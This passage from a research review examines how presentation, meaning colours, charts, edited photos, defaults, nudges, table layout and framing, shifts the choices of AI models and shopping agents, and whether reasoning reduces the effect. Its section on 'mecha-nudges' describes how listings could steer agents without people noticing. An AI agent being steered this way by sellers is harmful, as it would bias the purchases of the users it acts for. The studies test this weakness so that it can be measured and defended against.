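The colour effect shrank once more than 70% of the tokens were hidden, but it stayed statistically significant until 90% were hidden. The model already couldn't read the matrix at 80%, where its written reasoning showed no sign that it had seen the payoffs and its correct answers looked like guesses. Colour therefore still had an effect when the model could not read the payoffs. This is plausible because shading covers a whole cell, while a digit takes up only a few patches.

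### Is it the colour or the contrast?

No one seems to have published a repeat of Ong's matrix experiment on newer models. Related studies help to explain the effect. Models may have learned from their training data that green means good and red means bad, or they may favour whatever stands out.

Ide, Yamada and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Red, Thinking Bad*, found evidence that colours carry a learned meaning. They showed four small open models images of short sentences that mixed praise and criticism, and asked whether each sentence was positive, neutral or negative. On a scale from −1 to +1, colouring the positive words green or blue raised Qwen2-VL-7B's average rating by up to 0.42, and colouring the negative words red lowered it by up to 0.48. Two LLaVA models hardly reacted. Qwen2-VL-7B's sensitivity to colour also depended on the test. In longer texts with the praise in one half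 and the criticism in the other, its rating always followed the second half, whatever the colours.

Other results suggest that colour matters when it makes some words stand out from the rest. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, Lee, Yoon and Kim (2026) gave models two passages that supported different answers, one as text and the other as an image of text. Turning all the words in the image red, or the whole background yellow, did little to change which passage the models followed. Colouring only the words that contained the answer had a much larger effect.

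The closest test of colour's effect on choices used web pages. For *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?*, Yu, Yu and colleagues (2026) changed the styling of the first item on copies of five real pages, including Amazon's laptop listings and Booking's hotel listings, but kept its wording the same. A coloured background raised the share of trials in which agents clicked the item by an average of 11.7 percentage points across seven colours. OpenAI's Computer-Using Agent clicked it in 36% of trials on the original pages and 50% with an orange background. Changing the colour of the text had no consistent effect.

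GLM-4.1v-9B chose the item with a green background most often, in 77% of trials, but red and orange tied for second at 66%. A model that took red as a warning should have avoided the red item, so the background's contrast with its surroundings explains this result better than the colour's meaning does. Contrast explains Ong's results less well, because both shaded cells stood out from the rest of the matrix and only their colours were swapped. Contrast and meaning may both affect choices, to degrees that depend on the model and the setting.

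Colouring a single listing also adds a cue, like a best-seller badge, so it is a weaker test of invariance than recolouring a matrix.

Newer models may react to visual differences far subtler than colour. In *Evaluating Stochastic Collapse and Implicit Bias in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) told models to pick at random from four roses that were identical except that one had very slightly blurred edges. Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the blurred rose 44 times out of 50 with English instructions and all 50 times with Chinese ones. But that rose was third in the row, so a preference for the third position could produce the same result.

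### The same data as text, a table or a plot

Showing text as an image can change what a current model does with it. Lee and colleagues also gave 13 models a single passage that contradicted the answer each had given from memory. Judging by their figures, when the passage was an image rather than text, Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently adopted its answer 2.5 times as often on one dataset and 1.6 times as often on the other. GPT-5.4 also favoured the image, though less strongly. GPT-4o favoured the image on one dataset and the text on the other.

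In October 2026, Wang, Zhu and Chen compared tables with plots in *Do Multimodal Models Decide Consistently on Equivalent Optical Spectra?* A spectrum records how much light a material absorbs or lets through at each wavelength. The researchers gave models measured spectra of silicon structures and gold particles in six equivalent forms, four tables and two plots, and asked questions such as which of two dips lies at the longer wavelength. One plot had wavelength on its horizontal axis and the other had photon energy, which falls as wavelength rises. The table shows how many percentage points each plot added to a model's accuracy, compared with a table of wavelengths in nanometres.

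| Model | Silicon, wavelength plot | Silicon, energy plot | Gold, wavelength plot | Gold, energy plot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna Decisions | +15 | 0 | +9 | −20 |
| GPT-6 Luna, no reasoning | −10 | −20 | −2 | −34 |
| GPT-6 Luna, low reasoning | −5 | −6 | −3 | −3 |

The wavelength plot helped the decision model but hurt the text-writing model from the same family, so neither format is safer in general. Much of the accuracy lost with energy plots comes from the change of unit, since a plain table of energies also lowered accuracy on the gold spectra, by 13, 21 and 6 points.

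With a little reasoning, GPT-6 Luna gave the same answer in all six forms for 78% of the silicon questions and 87% of the gold ones, compared with 31% and 39% without reasoning. High accuracy explains most of this consistency, since a model that is nearly always right will nearly always give the same answer to every form of a question. Choices between payoffs have no correct answer, so accuracy can't make a model consistent in this way.

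### Reading a chance and betting on it

A chart can change an agent's choice if the agent misreads a payoff or its probability, or if it reads the values correctly but weighs them differently. Loza and Monadjemi (2026) tested reading and choosing separately in *How Do Artificial Agents Make Decisions in Light of Visual Data?*

In the reading test, four models had to state chances of winning, from 5% to 100%, shown as icon arrays (grids of small symbols), pie charts, bar charts, circles and triangles. GPT-4o was off by an average of 8.3 percentage points, Qwen3-VL 8B by 11.8, Gemma 4 by 12.8 and Granite 3.2 Vision by 20.3. The models read pie and bar charts most accurately. They tended to overestimate the chance from icon arrays and to underestimate it from circles and triangles.

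Only GPT-4o took the betting test. Each prompt gave the chance of winning a $100 prize, either as a chart or in words, and a price of entry between $10 and $100. GPT-4o then had to call one software tool to bet or another to decline. Loza and Monadjemi count a bet as rational when its expected return, 100p − c, is positive, where p is the chance of winning and c is the price in dollars. By that standard, about 80% of GPT-4o's decisions were rational. It declined 25.9% of the bets it should have taken and took 15.5% of those it should have declined.

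GPT-4o read pie and bar charts best, but its bets were closest to the rational ones with circles, icon arrays and text. With pie and bar charts, its share of rational decisions dropped when the expected return was high.

Two agents can decline the same bet for different reasons. Suppose a bet costs $60 and has a 65% chance of paying $100, for an expected profit of $5. One agent misreads the chart as showing 57%, calculates an expected loss of $3, and declines. Another reads 65% correctly but declines because it wants a larger margin before it risks $60. Printing the percentage beside the chart would change the first agent's decision but not that of the second, which may just be cautious.

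A rough calculation suggests that misreading explains less than half of GPT-4o's departures from expected value. If an agent always follows its own estimate, an error of 8 points changes its decision only when the price lies in the $8 between the true value of the bet and the estimated one. Prices ranged up to $100, so this would affect about 8% of decisions, compared with the 20% observed. (In 10 of the 200 combinations of chance and price, the expected return is exactly zero and neither choice is a mistake.)

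Misreading is an even less likely explanation for the drop at high returns. At a 95% chance and a price of $10, an agent could misread the chart by 80 points and still be right to bet. Confusing the winning part of a pie chart with the losing part would reverse the decision, but GPT-4o read pie charts well when asked only for the number. Nobody checked whether it reads charts equally well while deciding. Asking for the estimate and the bet in the same reply would help test this, although stating a number first might change the bet.

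The design comes from *Let's Gamble* (Bancilhon, Liu and Ottley, 2020), in which 300 people chose between lotteries and sure sums, with real bonuses. Each person saw one of the five chart types or plain text. Icon arrays led to choices closest to expected value, while people who saw triangles took far more risk. In related work by the same group, people also read icon arrays most accurately, followed by pie charts, bars, triangles and circles. So the chart people read most accurately also led to the choices closest to expected value, which wasn't true of GPT-4o. Even so, *Decoupling Judgment and Decision Making* (2023), which tested people on both judgment and decision tasks, concludes that judgments "cannot be safely used as proxy tasks for decision making".

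Newer models can also make use of charts and still decide worse. Dai, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Deciding*, put nine models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 mini, in the role of a chief executive. Adding business charts to a written report raised the models' average score for forecasting risks from 0.46 to 0.70 out of 1. It lowered their average score for reallocating a budget from 0.66 to 0.59, and every model got worse at this task, even though their budgets reflected the evidence in the charts more closely. The charts contained trends that the report left out, so adding them changed the information the models had as well as how it was presented. Still, the result suggests that a model that reads charts well may not make good decisions based on them.

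### Edited photographs

Shopping and travel agents handle more photographs than payoff matrices. In *Visual Persuasion*, Cherep, Pranav M R and colleagues (2026) used an image-editing model to make pictures of products, houses, hotels and job candidates more appealing while keeping the main subject recognisable. Nine models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, then chose between pictures, with each pair shown in both orders to control for position bias. Simple edits raised a picture's probability of being chosen by about 20 to 40 percentage points. The edits also swayed people. Standardising the style of the two pictures before the choice only partly removed the effect on models.

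These effects are large, but they are weaker evidence against decision invariance than Ong's results. Some edits gave a hotel room better furniture, a house a greener garden or a candidate a business suit. Cherep and colleagues acknowledge that such changes may make an option more useful, so that choosing it more often is partly rational. A traveller who books a room because the picture shows a better sofa is responding to a relevant difference, even if the real room has no such sofa. The original picture also can't be recovered from the edited one, whereas Ong's recoloured matrix still contains every payoff.

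## Do defaults and other nudges steer agents as they steer people?

Defaults and other nudges usually push agents in the same direction as people. Whether they affect agents more strongly than people depends on the model and the nudge, and many of the largest effects come from tests that no one has run on people.

Choice architecture is the design of the setting in which someone chooses. A nudge is a feature of that setting that shifts choices without removing options or changing payoffs. A default is the option you get if you do nothing. A suggestion points to one option, and highlighting makes some information easier to notice or obtain. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (Frey and Ethayarajh, 2026) cites a finding that making enrolment the default in US retirement plans raised participation among new staff from 49% to 86%.

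### A grid of hidden prizes

Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025), in *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, gave agents a game that Callaway, Hardy and Griffiths had designed for people. The agent sees a table with a row for each type of prize and a column for each basket. Each cell hides how many of that prize the basket holds, from 0 to 10 and 5 on average. The agent can call one software tool to reveal a cell, usually for 2 points, and another to pick a basket. If p lists the points each prize is worth and B lists the contents of the chosen basket, the reward is

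r = p · B,

which means multiplying each prize's points by the number in the basket and adding the results. The agent's earnings are the reward minus the cost of revealing cells.

In an example from the instructions, the player has revealed three cells for 6 points:

| Prize | Basket 1 | Basket 2 | Basket 3 | Basket 4 | Basket 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: 23 points | ? | 4 | ? | 5 | ? |
| B: 7 points | ? | ? | 3 | ? | ? |

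The player picks basket 4, which turns out to hold 4 B prizes. The reward is 5 × 23 + 4 × 7 = 143 points, and the earnings are 143 − 6 = 137. The prize values always add up to 30, so a basket picked blindly is worth 30 × 5 = 150 points on average. An agent that reveals too many cells can therefore do worse than one that picks at random.

The researchers tested four nudges, and each changed more than the presentation.

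| Nudge | What happens | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Default | The agent can accept one basket before revealing anything | The instructions explain that this basket would pay the most if all prizes had equal value |
| Suggestion | A message points to a random basket, either at the start or after a first choice | The largest number in that basket, free of charge, and a sixth basket to choose from |
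| Highlighting | Revealing cells in one random row costs 1 point instead of 3 | Cheaper information |
| "Optimal" nudge | Six cells are visible from the start, three of them selected to help people choose well | Six free numbers |

The default can be misleading. With the prize values above, a basket with 3 A and 8 B prizes holds more prizes than one with 6 A and 3 B, but is worth 125 points rather than 159. Every nudge adds information or makes it easier to get, so the study tests how well agents use cues and doesn't test decision invariance.

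### How the agents compared with the original players

The final version of the study, *AI agents are sensitive to nudges* (Cherep, Maes and Singh, 2026), tested 14 models, up from 8. It compared the models with Callaway and colleagues' human players, using the same prize values, costs and baskets.

| Response to the nudge | People | Models that did it significantly more often |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the default basket | 88% | GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Claude 3 Haiku and o3 Mini (100%), GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-5 Mini (99%), Gemini 1.5 Flash (94%) |
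| Chose the basket suggested at the start | 35% | Eight models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 Mini |
| Chose the basket suggested after a first choice | 25% | Many models, at 42% to 77% |
| Revealed the cheap row first when another prize was worth more | 57% | Eight models, from GPT-4o (83%) to Gemini 1.5 Pro (100%) |

GPT-5, o3 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet did not differ significantly from people on any of these measures. Gemini 2.5 Flash and o3 Mini switched to a late suggestion less often than people did, at 13% and 7% of the time respectively. Yet o3 Mini followed early suggestions more often than people did, although the timing of a suggestion does not affect what a basket is worth.

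The default's effect on models was closer to its effect on people than the word "hypersensitive" implies. Without the nudge, people chose the same basket 51% of the time, and most models chose it about as often. The default raised that rate by 37 percentage points for people and by about 49 for the models that always took it. In the 2025 version, people accepted the default about equally often whether or not it was the best basket.

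Blindly accepting the default also earned a high score. It raised people's average score from 161 points to 175. GPT-4o Mini, which wastes points by revealing far too many cells, rose from 143 to 179.5. GPT-4o, o3 Mini and Claude 3 Haiku earned the same 179.5 points, presumably because all four models took the default every time. The best possible strategy earns about 184 points.

Early suggestions slightly raised people's earnings but lowered those of some models. Without a suggestion, GPT-4o and people both earned about 171 points. With an early suggestion, people earned 172, but none of the eight models in the 2025 version earned more than 159, so GPT-4o lost at least 12 points. A random suggestion gives little reason to prefer a basket, and an agent that trusts it too much stops looking for a better one.

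The "optimal" nudges were a test of whether agents benefit from seeing better information but no more of it. People earned 163 points when all six visible cells were random, 170 when three of them held the most extreme values, and 175 when those three were chosen using a model of human decision-making. GPT-5's earnings also rose, from 172 to 177 to 180. GPT-4o Mini earned between 130 and 138 in all three conditions.

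More reasoning made agents less likely to take the default. GPT-5 took it 99% of the time with minimal reasoning, but with medium reasoning it took the default less often than people did. In the default task, low reasoning cost nearly 30 times as much as minimal reasoning, and medium reasoning cost more than 100 times as much.

### Two products in a web shop

*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior* (Cherep, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tests nudges in an online shop rather than a prize grid. It uses ABxLab, software that changes a web page before the agent sees it. The agent has two product pages open in separate tabs and must put the best product in the cart. It reads the text of the pages but sees no pictures. Seventeen models chose between 50 pairs of products, with a short message on the first product, on the second, or on neither. There were ten messages, such as "This product is a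 best seller!"

The order in which the agent views the products is the only factor studied that leaves the information unchanged. Prices and ratings are facts about the products. The messages add claims, and some change the offer itself. For example, "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a discount, and a product that can't be returned is a worse deal.

Thirty people also made 50 choices each between the same pairs of products, with the same messages but in a simpler interface. The table compares them with the 17 models by the change in the probability of choosing a product, in percentage points. The models' figures for order show only the size of the change.

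| Factor | People | Median model | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher rating | 5.0 | 48.8 | 2.9 to 81.2 |
| Lower price | 9.4 | 24.2 | −0.9 to 34.3 |
| Message | 9.9 | 8.8 | −4.0 to 37.2 |
| Viewed first | 4.0 | 10.0 | 0.3 to 88.8 |

Nine of the 17 models, including o3 and GPT-5 Mini, responded less to the messages than people did, so these figures don't support Cherep and colleagues' conclusion that the models' biases exceed people's on every dimension. Claude Sonnet 4 had the largest response, at 37 points. The human figures are also imprecise, since only the messages had a statistically significant effect on people.

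Models and people differed most in how they responded to ratings. A large effect isn't necessarily a bias, because an agent told only to buy the best product has good reason to choose the one with the higher rating. But the size of the difference between products hardly mattered, which looks less sensible. Once one product was clearly cheaper, for example, lowering its price further had little effect.

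The messages became much more powerful when the researchers used pairs with equal ratings and then made the prices equal too.

| Model | Original pairs | Equal ratings | Equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 30.7 | 34.4 | 62.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 37.2 | 43.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-5 | 13.4 | 21.7 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 7.7 | 18.7 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1.4 | 2.4 | 9.7 |

Across all 17 models, the median effect rose from 9 points to 39. This suggests that many agents compare ratings first, then prices, and follow a message only when both are equal. People were not given this version of the test, and they might also have relied on the message if nothing else had separated the products.

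Describing a product as the top pick of Wirecutter, a product-review site, had the largest average effect, followed by "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" and the best-seller message.

Agents readily changed their priorities when told what the user cared about. In tests with six of the models, saying that the user didn't trust expert recommendations almost eliminated their effect, and saying that the user valued them made the agents follow them nearly every time. Stating a preference worked far better than telling agents to ignore position did in Allouah and colleagues' mock shop. But it also tended to make agents neglect everything else, so those told that the user valued expert advice paid little attention to price or rating.

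### Groceries that are already selected

In September 2026, Halimeh, Kaltenpoth and colleagues, in *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents*, tested 3,600 agents that operate a web browser by clicking buttons and moving between pages. Each agent had to buy ingredients for a meal from an online grocery shop, choosing one of two products in each of six categories. Six models were tested, with 600 agents each, and half of all the agents used extended reasoning.

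One group saw a neutral shop. For a second group, one product in each category was already selected. Of the nudges in this section, this default comes closest to an equivalent presentation, because it adds no facts about the products and leaves both products available, but an agent might take the selection for a recommendation. A third group saw one of the products labeled as having the highest customer satisfaction in its category, which does add information.

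Each nudge favoured one set of products for half of the agents and the other set for the rest, so agents that ignored it would choose the favoured products 50% of the time. The table shows the estimated share that kept the default.

| Model | No reasoning | High reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 84% | 73% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 89% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 84% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 93% | 88% |
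| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92% | 90% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 99% |

With high reasoning, the default no longer influenced Gemini 3.5 Flash, but it still influenced the other five models. Across all six models, reasoning reduced the share from about 92% to 86%.

The satisfaction label had a stronger effect, and reasoning slightly increased it, from 96% to 98%. Halimeh and colleagues conclude that reasoning changes which nudges work but doesn't protect agents from them. The evidence that it changes which nudges work comes mainly from two small models, GPT-5.4-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5. Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed the label every time with or without reasoning, and GPT-5.4 followed it very slightly less often with reasoning.

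Following the label may also be the right decision, because the user stated no preferences and customer satisfaction is a reasonable guide to which tomatoes or coffee to buy. The effect of the default is better evidence that something other than the products drives the choice.

The study had no human group, but it adapts an experiment by Ingendahl and colleagues in which both nudges also worked on people. Halimeh and colleagues report that the agents responded more strongly than those people did. The difference in effect size is only a rough guide, because the original shop was in German and its participants did not receive the agents' prompt.

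### Nudges that work on machines

If agents and people respond differently, a seller could write listings that influence agents while shoppers notice nothing. Frey and Ethayarajh call a change in how a choice is presented a "mecha-nudge" if AI agents respond to it systematically and people can still decide about as well as before. The definition doesn't require intent, so someone who copies the style of a successful listing may create a mecha-nudge by accident.

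Their formal definition measures how much a listing tells an observer about a decision. Let X be the listing and Z the agent's decision to select it or pass. The usable information is

I(X → Z) = H(Z) − H(Z | X).

Here H(Z) is the best available predictor's uncertainty about the decision without the listing, and H(Z | X) is its uncertainty with the listing. Both are averages of −log₂ q, where q is the probability the predictor gave to the decision the agent actually made. If the agent selects half of all listings, a predictor without the listing gives each decision a probability of 50%, so H(Z) is 1 bit. If the predictor gives every actual decision a probability of 80% with the listing, H(Z | X) is −log₂ 0.8, or about 0.32 bits, so the listing contains about 0.68 bits of usable information.

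A rewriting τ of the listing is a mecha-nudge if it meets two conditions:

I_M(τ(X) → Z) > I_M(X → Z)

I_H(τ(X) → A) ≥ I_H(X → A) − ε.

The subscripts M and H stand for machine and human predictors, A is a person's decision, and ε is a small permitted loss. The first condition requires the agent's decision to become more predictable from the listing. The agent could, for example, more reliably buy a good product or reject a bad one. The second condition limits how much less predictable people's decisions may become, but the decisions themselves can change, so a rewrite that changed many people's minds could still qualify.

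Frey and Ethayarajh looked for this pattern on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They had data on about 1 million listings created before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 5 million created afterwards. For a sample of these listings, GPT-5-mini decided whether to select or pass on each one. The researchers then trained a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, to predict those decisions with and without the listing's text.

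The usable information rose from 0.645 bits before ChatGPT to 0.788 bits afterwards, an increase of 0.143 out of a possible 0.355. In terms of the example above, the predictor typically gave the actual decision a probability of about 78% before and about 86% afterwards. The increase was largest for pet supplies and clothing, and close to zero for art and collectibles.

Several checks make simpler explanations less likely. Official drug labels, which sellers can't freely rewrite, showed no increase. Having GPT-5-mini rephrase old listings added only 0.019 bits, and a detector classified fewer than 4% of the newer listings as mostly AI-written. Controlling for price, reviews and other listing features reduced the increase to 0.117 bits.

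525 people each judged about 20 listings, half from each period. They said whether each product appealed to them and estimated the chance that a well-informed guesser would predict their answer. By this measure, the newer listings differed from the older ones by −0.015 bits of usable information (95% interval −0.044 to 0.014), so any loss was small.

These results fit the definition, but they don't show that anyone has steered an agent. The older and newer listings describe different products, so nobody observed the rewriting τ. The typical newer listing is also twice as long, and sellers may have begun to give more useful facts, although length alone didn't predict the increase. The comparison also uses a trained predictor for the machine but people's guesses about their own predictability for the humans. A direct test would rewrite listings without changing the facts and show both versions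 to agents and shoppers.

### The size of the effects in agents and people

Whether agents look unusually easy to steer depends on which human result they are compared with. The grocery shop's default moved agents from 50% to between 86% and 92%, a change of 36 to 42 percentage points. That is close to the 37 points by which defaults moved people in both the prize grid and the retirement plans, but far more than the average of roughly 6% to 9% that Cherep, Ma and colleagues cite from reviews of nudges in people. Choosing tomatoes is very different from saving for a pension, so only the prize grid allows a close comparison for defaults.

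Agents resemble people less in how they respond to product order. People in the ABxLab experiment showed a small preference for the product they saw first, which could have been due to chance. GPT-4.1 Nano favoured the first product by 89 points, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the second by 35. When ratings and prices were equal, most models leaned towards the second product.

Copies of one model may also respond far more uniformly than a group of people. The default changed the decisions of many new employees, but 14% still stayed out of the retirement plan. Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the product with the satisfaction label all 1,200 times, so a shop that used this label could have steered every customer who sent that agent.

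## Why does presentation change the choice, and does reasoning first prevent it?

Presentation can change a model's choice by making some facts harder to find, by giving some values more weight than others, or by tipping a decision that was already close. Reasoning before answering seems to remove much of the effect when the payoffs determine which option is better, but it helps less when the answer depends on unstated preferences.

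### Finding the right cell

An agent can't compare prices correctly if it takes a price from the wrong place in a table. *Table Serialization Determines Which Relations Language Models Preserve* (Ma, Chithanar and colleagues, 2026) tested how often this happens with tables of 256 made-up values. Each question identified a row by its value in one column and asked for the value in another, such as the salary of the employee called Bob. There were 300 tables in each of five shapes, ranging from 64 rows and 4 columns to 4 rows and 64 columns. The models were Qwen2.5-Coder 3B, Qwen2.5 3B and Phi-3.5 Mini, which are all small and now old.

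The researchers wrote each table in two ways. The row-by-row version listed the column headings once at the top, then gave each row its own line, such as "Alice Sales 72000". The column-by-column version gave each column its own line, starting with its heading, such as "Column Salary: 72000 95000 83000". Both versions contain every cell and heading, so they are equivalent.

Accuracy was 42 to 54 percentage points higher with row-by-row text on the tallest tables, and 35 to 59 points higher with column-by-column text on the widest. The wrong answers suggest why, and the table shows where Qwen2.5-Coder's answers came from in the two worst cases.

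| Table and format | From the right row | From the right column | Exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 rows and 64 columns, row by row | 69.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% |
| 64 rows and 4 columns, column by column | 7.0% | 77.0% | 6.7% |

In both cases, the text consisted of four lines of 64 values each. The model usually found the right line but picked the wrong value from it. Picking a value at random would give the right line 25% of the time and the right position in the line 1.6% of the time.

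Ma and colleagues use the term "relational locality" for this pattern, in which models recover a relation more reliably when the text keeps the related items close together. If an agent is comparing a few flights with dozens of details each, row-by-row text might lead it to mistake a flight's baggage fee for its fare. If it is comparing dozens of flights with a few details each, column-by-column text might lead it to match a flight with another flight's fare.

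Average accuracy can hide this. In a second experiment with 16 table shapes, the two formats scored 34.0% and 36.4% overall, but on tables with 4 rows and 32 columns, column-by-column text scored 58% and row-by-row text 8%. The overall accuracy of column-by-column text fell to 6% when the headings appeared once at the top instead of each beside its values.

The pattern also appears outside tables. Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Coder a list of records such as "Red=apple" and asked which value two groups shared. With 16 values per group, accuracy was 33% when each group's records were listed together and 11% when the groups were fully mixed.

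These experiments measured only the models' answers, and Ma and colleagues say they identify no mechanism. Lookup errors are also an unlikely explanation for many of the effects in earlier sections. A prisoner's dilemma has only four pairs of payoffs to keep track of, and Sobotka and colleagues found the letter bias in models whose internal activity still held information about the opponent.

### Wording that favours different values

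Wording could also change what a model treats as important. In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) reworded 24,070 two-option problems about moral dilemmas, medical triage, US Supreme Court cases and conflicts between social roles. They used three kinds of rewording:

- describing the scenario in terms that favour particular values, such as care for others or freedom of expression;
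- stressing the short-term consequences of one option and the long-term consequences of the other;
- describing one option more vividly.

The new wording always favoured the option the model had originally rejected. The table shows the percentage of decisions that flipped, with the figure for an ordinary paraphrase in brackets.

| Rewording | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
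| Values | 39.9 (18.0) | 36.3 (21.4) | 47.2 (21.5) |
| Time | 30.2 (23.3) | 23.0 (15.9) | 37.9 (19.8) |
| Vividness | 17.4 (18.5) | 8.6 (11.3) | 14.0 (14.0) |

Value-laden wording had the largest effect, while vivid wording flipped no more decisions than a paraphrase did. Some of the value-laden wording probably doesn't preserve the facts, although Hwang and colleagues describe all three kinds of wording as doing so. In their example, "a post with harmful ideology" can become "a contested idea raising an open debate". A reader of the second phrase can't tell that the ideology was called harmful, so the change is closer to a cue than to an equivalent rewording.

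To see what happens inside the models, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each of which updates a long list of numbers called the hidden state. After the last layer, the model turns the hidden state into a score for every token. The logit lens does this conversion early, at each layer:

ℓ(h) = W · h,

where h is the hidden state and W is the matrix that the model normally uses at the end. The highest-scoring tokens give a rough idea of what the hidden state represents at that point.

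The researchers measured how much the rewording changed the original choice's lead over the alternative. If the lead went from 2 points to −1, for example, the change is −3. In the middle to final layers, this change began to differ sharply between decisions that flipped and those that didn't. That timing is weak evidence about the cause, because a changed answer has to appear in the last layers whatever produced it.

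The tokens are more informative for some kinds of wording than for others. Wording about time raised the scores of "immediate" and "instantly" in Mistral, which suggests that it made urgency more prominent. Value-laden wording produced mostly word fragments and tokens from assorted languages. Hwang and colleagues interpret this as a change spread across the model's representation of values. That is possible, but tokens this hard to interpret would fit other explanations too. The models' behaviour is still better evidence that wording activates different values.

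For time, some evidence also comes from changing the hidden states directly. The researchers identified the directions in which wording about time and vividness moved Llama's hidden state, and removed them as part of a larger intervention. The wording about time flipped 13% of decisions with the full intervention, compared with 46% when the researchers left out the removal step.

### Decisions that are nearly tied

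A small change in presentation matters more when two options are almost equally attractive. Huang, Teng and colleagues (2026), in *Consider, Then Choose*, tested this by giving Qwen3-8B questions with 20 possible answers, such as what a bank's customer wants to do. They first asked the model about each answer separately, so that order couldn't matter, and calculated how strongly it favoured its best answer. Then they showed it all 20 answers in a list, once in the original order and once shuffled.

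| Probability of the best answer when judged separately | Decisions changed by shuffling the list |
|---|---|
| Below 0.8 | More than a third |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 30% |
| 0.9 to 0.999 | About 17% |
| 0.999 or above | 7% |

In at least 90% of the cases where shuffling the options changed the answer, the old answer, the new one or both were among the three the model had rated highest. Longer lists also made near-ties more common. Shuffling changed about 5% of answers with two options and 17% to 19% with 20.

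The disease problem is an extreme case, because its two options have the same expected value. Chandramouli and Gernand's scenarios have the same structure, and more details about the options broke the tie. Two cards of details cut the gap between gain and loss wording from 62 points to 11 for GPT-4.1 and from 69 to 2 for Qwen3 235B. GPT-4o-mini doesn't fit this explanation, because its gap fell to 36 points with two cards but grew again with more.

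How close a decision is helps to explain whether it changes, but something else must cause the change, such as a misread cell, a loaded word or a habit of taking the first option. These causes can also change decisions that don't look close. For example, GPT-6 Luna Decisions changed some of its confident classifications when Zhang and colleagues reversed the permitted answers.

### Twenty models and three pairs of gambles

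If near-ties make a model easy to sway, calculating exactly what each option is worth should make it steadier. The main evidence for this comes from Ge and colleagues, who compared reasoning models, trained to work through a problem before answering, with conversational models, which answer without such extended working. They used three pairs of gambles:

| Pair | Option A | Option B | Expected value of A | Expected value of B |
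|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% chance of 100 | 34% chance of 96 | 33 | 32.64 |
| 2 | 80% chance of 5,000 | 3,500 for certain | 4,000 | 3,500 |
| 3 | 10% chance of 7 | 20% chance of 4 | 0.70 | 0.80 |

Each pair also appeared as losses, for example a 33% chance of losing 100 against a 34% chance of losing 96. The researchers varied the order of the options, the type of explanation they asked for, and whether the model saw stated probabilities or a history of past payoffs. This made 324 questions, and each model answered every question ten times.

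Seven of the 20 models were widely used ones: OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro, DeepSeek's Chat and R1, and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Another seven were finished versions of the open-weight Qwen and Olmo models, and the other six were versions of Olmo 3 saved partway through training. For comparison, 360 people in the United States chose between the same gambles.

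The seven widely used models fell into two groups. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all reasoning models, chose much like *economicus*, the imaginary decision-maker that cares only about expected value. Their choices had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with those of *economicus*, compared with less than 0.5 for the other four models and 0.14 for people. None of the seven chose much like people. Claude Haiku 4.5 came closest, with a correlation of 0.42 between its choices and people's.

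Reasoning models were almost unaffected by the order of the gambles, while conversational models often changed their choice. This held even though the expected values in the first pair differ by only 0.36. Multiplying the numbers correctly still shows that one option is clearly worth more.

### Calculating order consistency

As a formula, Ge and colleagues' measure of order consistency is

1 − (1/|X|) Σ_x |max p(x′) − min p(x′)|.

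X is the set of problems, |X| is the number of problems in it, and p(x′) is the share of answers that are option A when problem x appears in order x′. The maximum and minimum are taken over all orders of x. The table shows invented results for a model given the three pairs in both orders.

| Pair | Chooses A when A is first | Chooses A when A is second | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
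| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |

The average difference is (0.5 + 0.1 + 0) / 3 = 0.2, so the order consistency is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

With only ten answers per question, chance lowers this score. An agent that chooses by tossing a fair coin should score 1, but two sets of ten tosses differ by about 0.18 on average, so its measured score would be about 0.82. Conversational models were less decisive than reasoning models, so chance may account for part of their lower consistency. That part is probably small, since Ge and colleagues found that taking 50 answers instead of ten changed the results little.

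### Gains and losses in the gambles

Reasoning models also scored much higher than conversational models on what Ge and colleagues call frame consistency. This result is weaker evidence about decision invariance, because these gambles change the payoffs, and winning 100 and losing 100 are different outcomes. The disease problem instead describes a single outcome in two ways.

The formula for frame consistency is

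1 − average of |p(gain) − (1 − p(loss))|,

where each p is the probability of choosing option A. An agent gets full marks if it takes one option when the sums are gains and the other when they are losses. *Economicus* switches in this way in all three pairs, but a consistently cautious agent may not. Suppose it prefers a sure gain of 3,500 to an 80% chance of 5,000, and a sure loss of 3,500 to an 80% chance of losing 5,000. Both probabilities are then 0, the difference is |0 − 1| = 1, and the agent scores 0 on that pair. Yet the same agent could choose the certain option under both wordings of the disease problem.

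People also scored closer to reasoning models than to conversational ones on order and frame consistency. But their scores describe the whole group, so a group that split evenly between the options in every condition would get a perfect score on both measures, even if many of its members changed their choices.

### Stated odds and past payoffs

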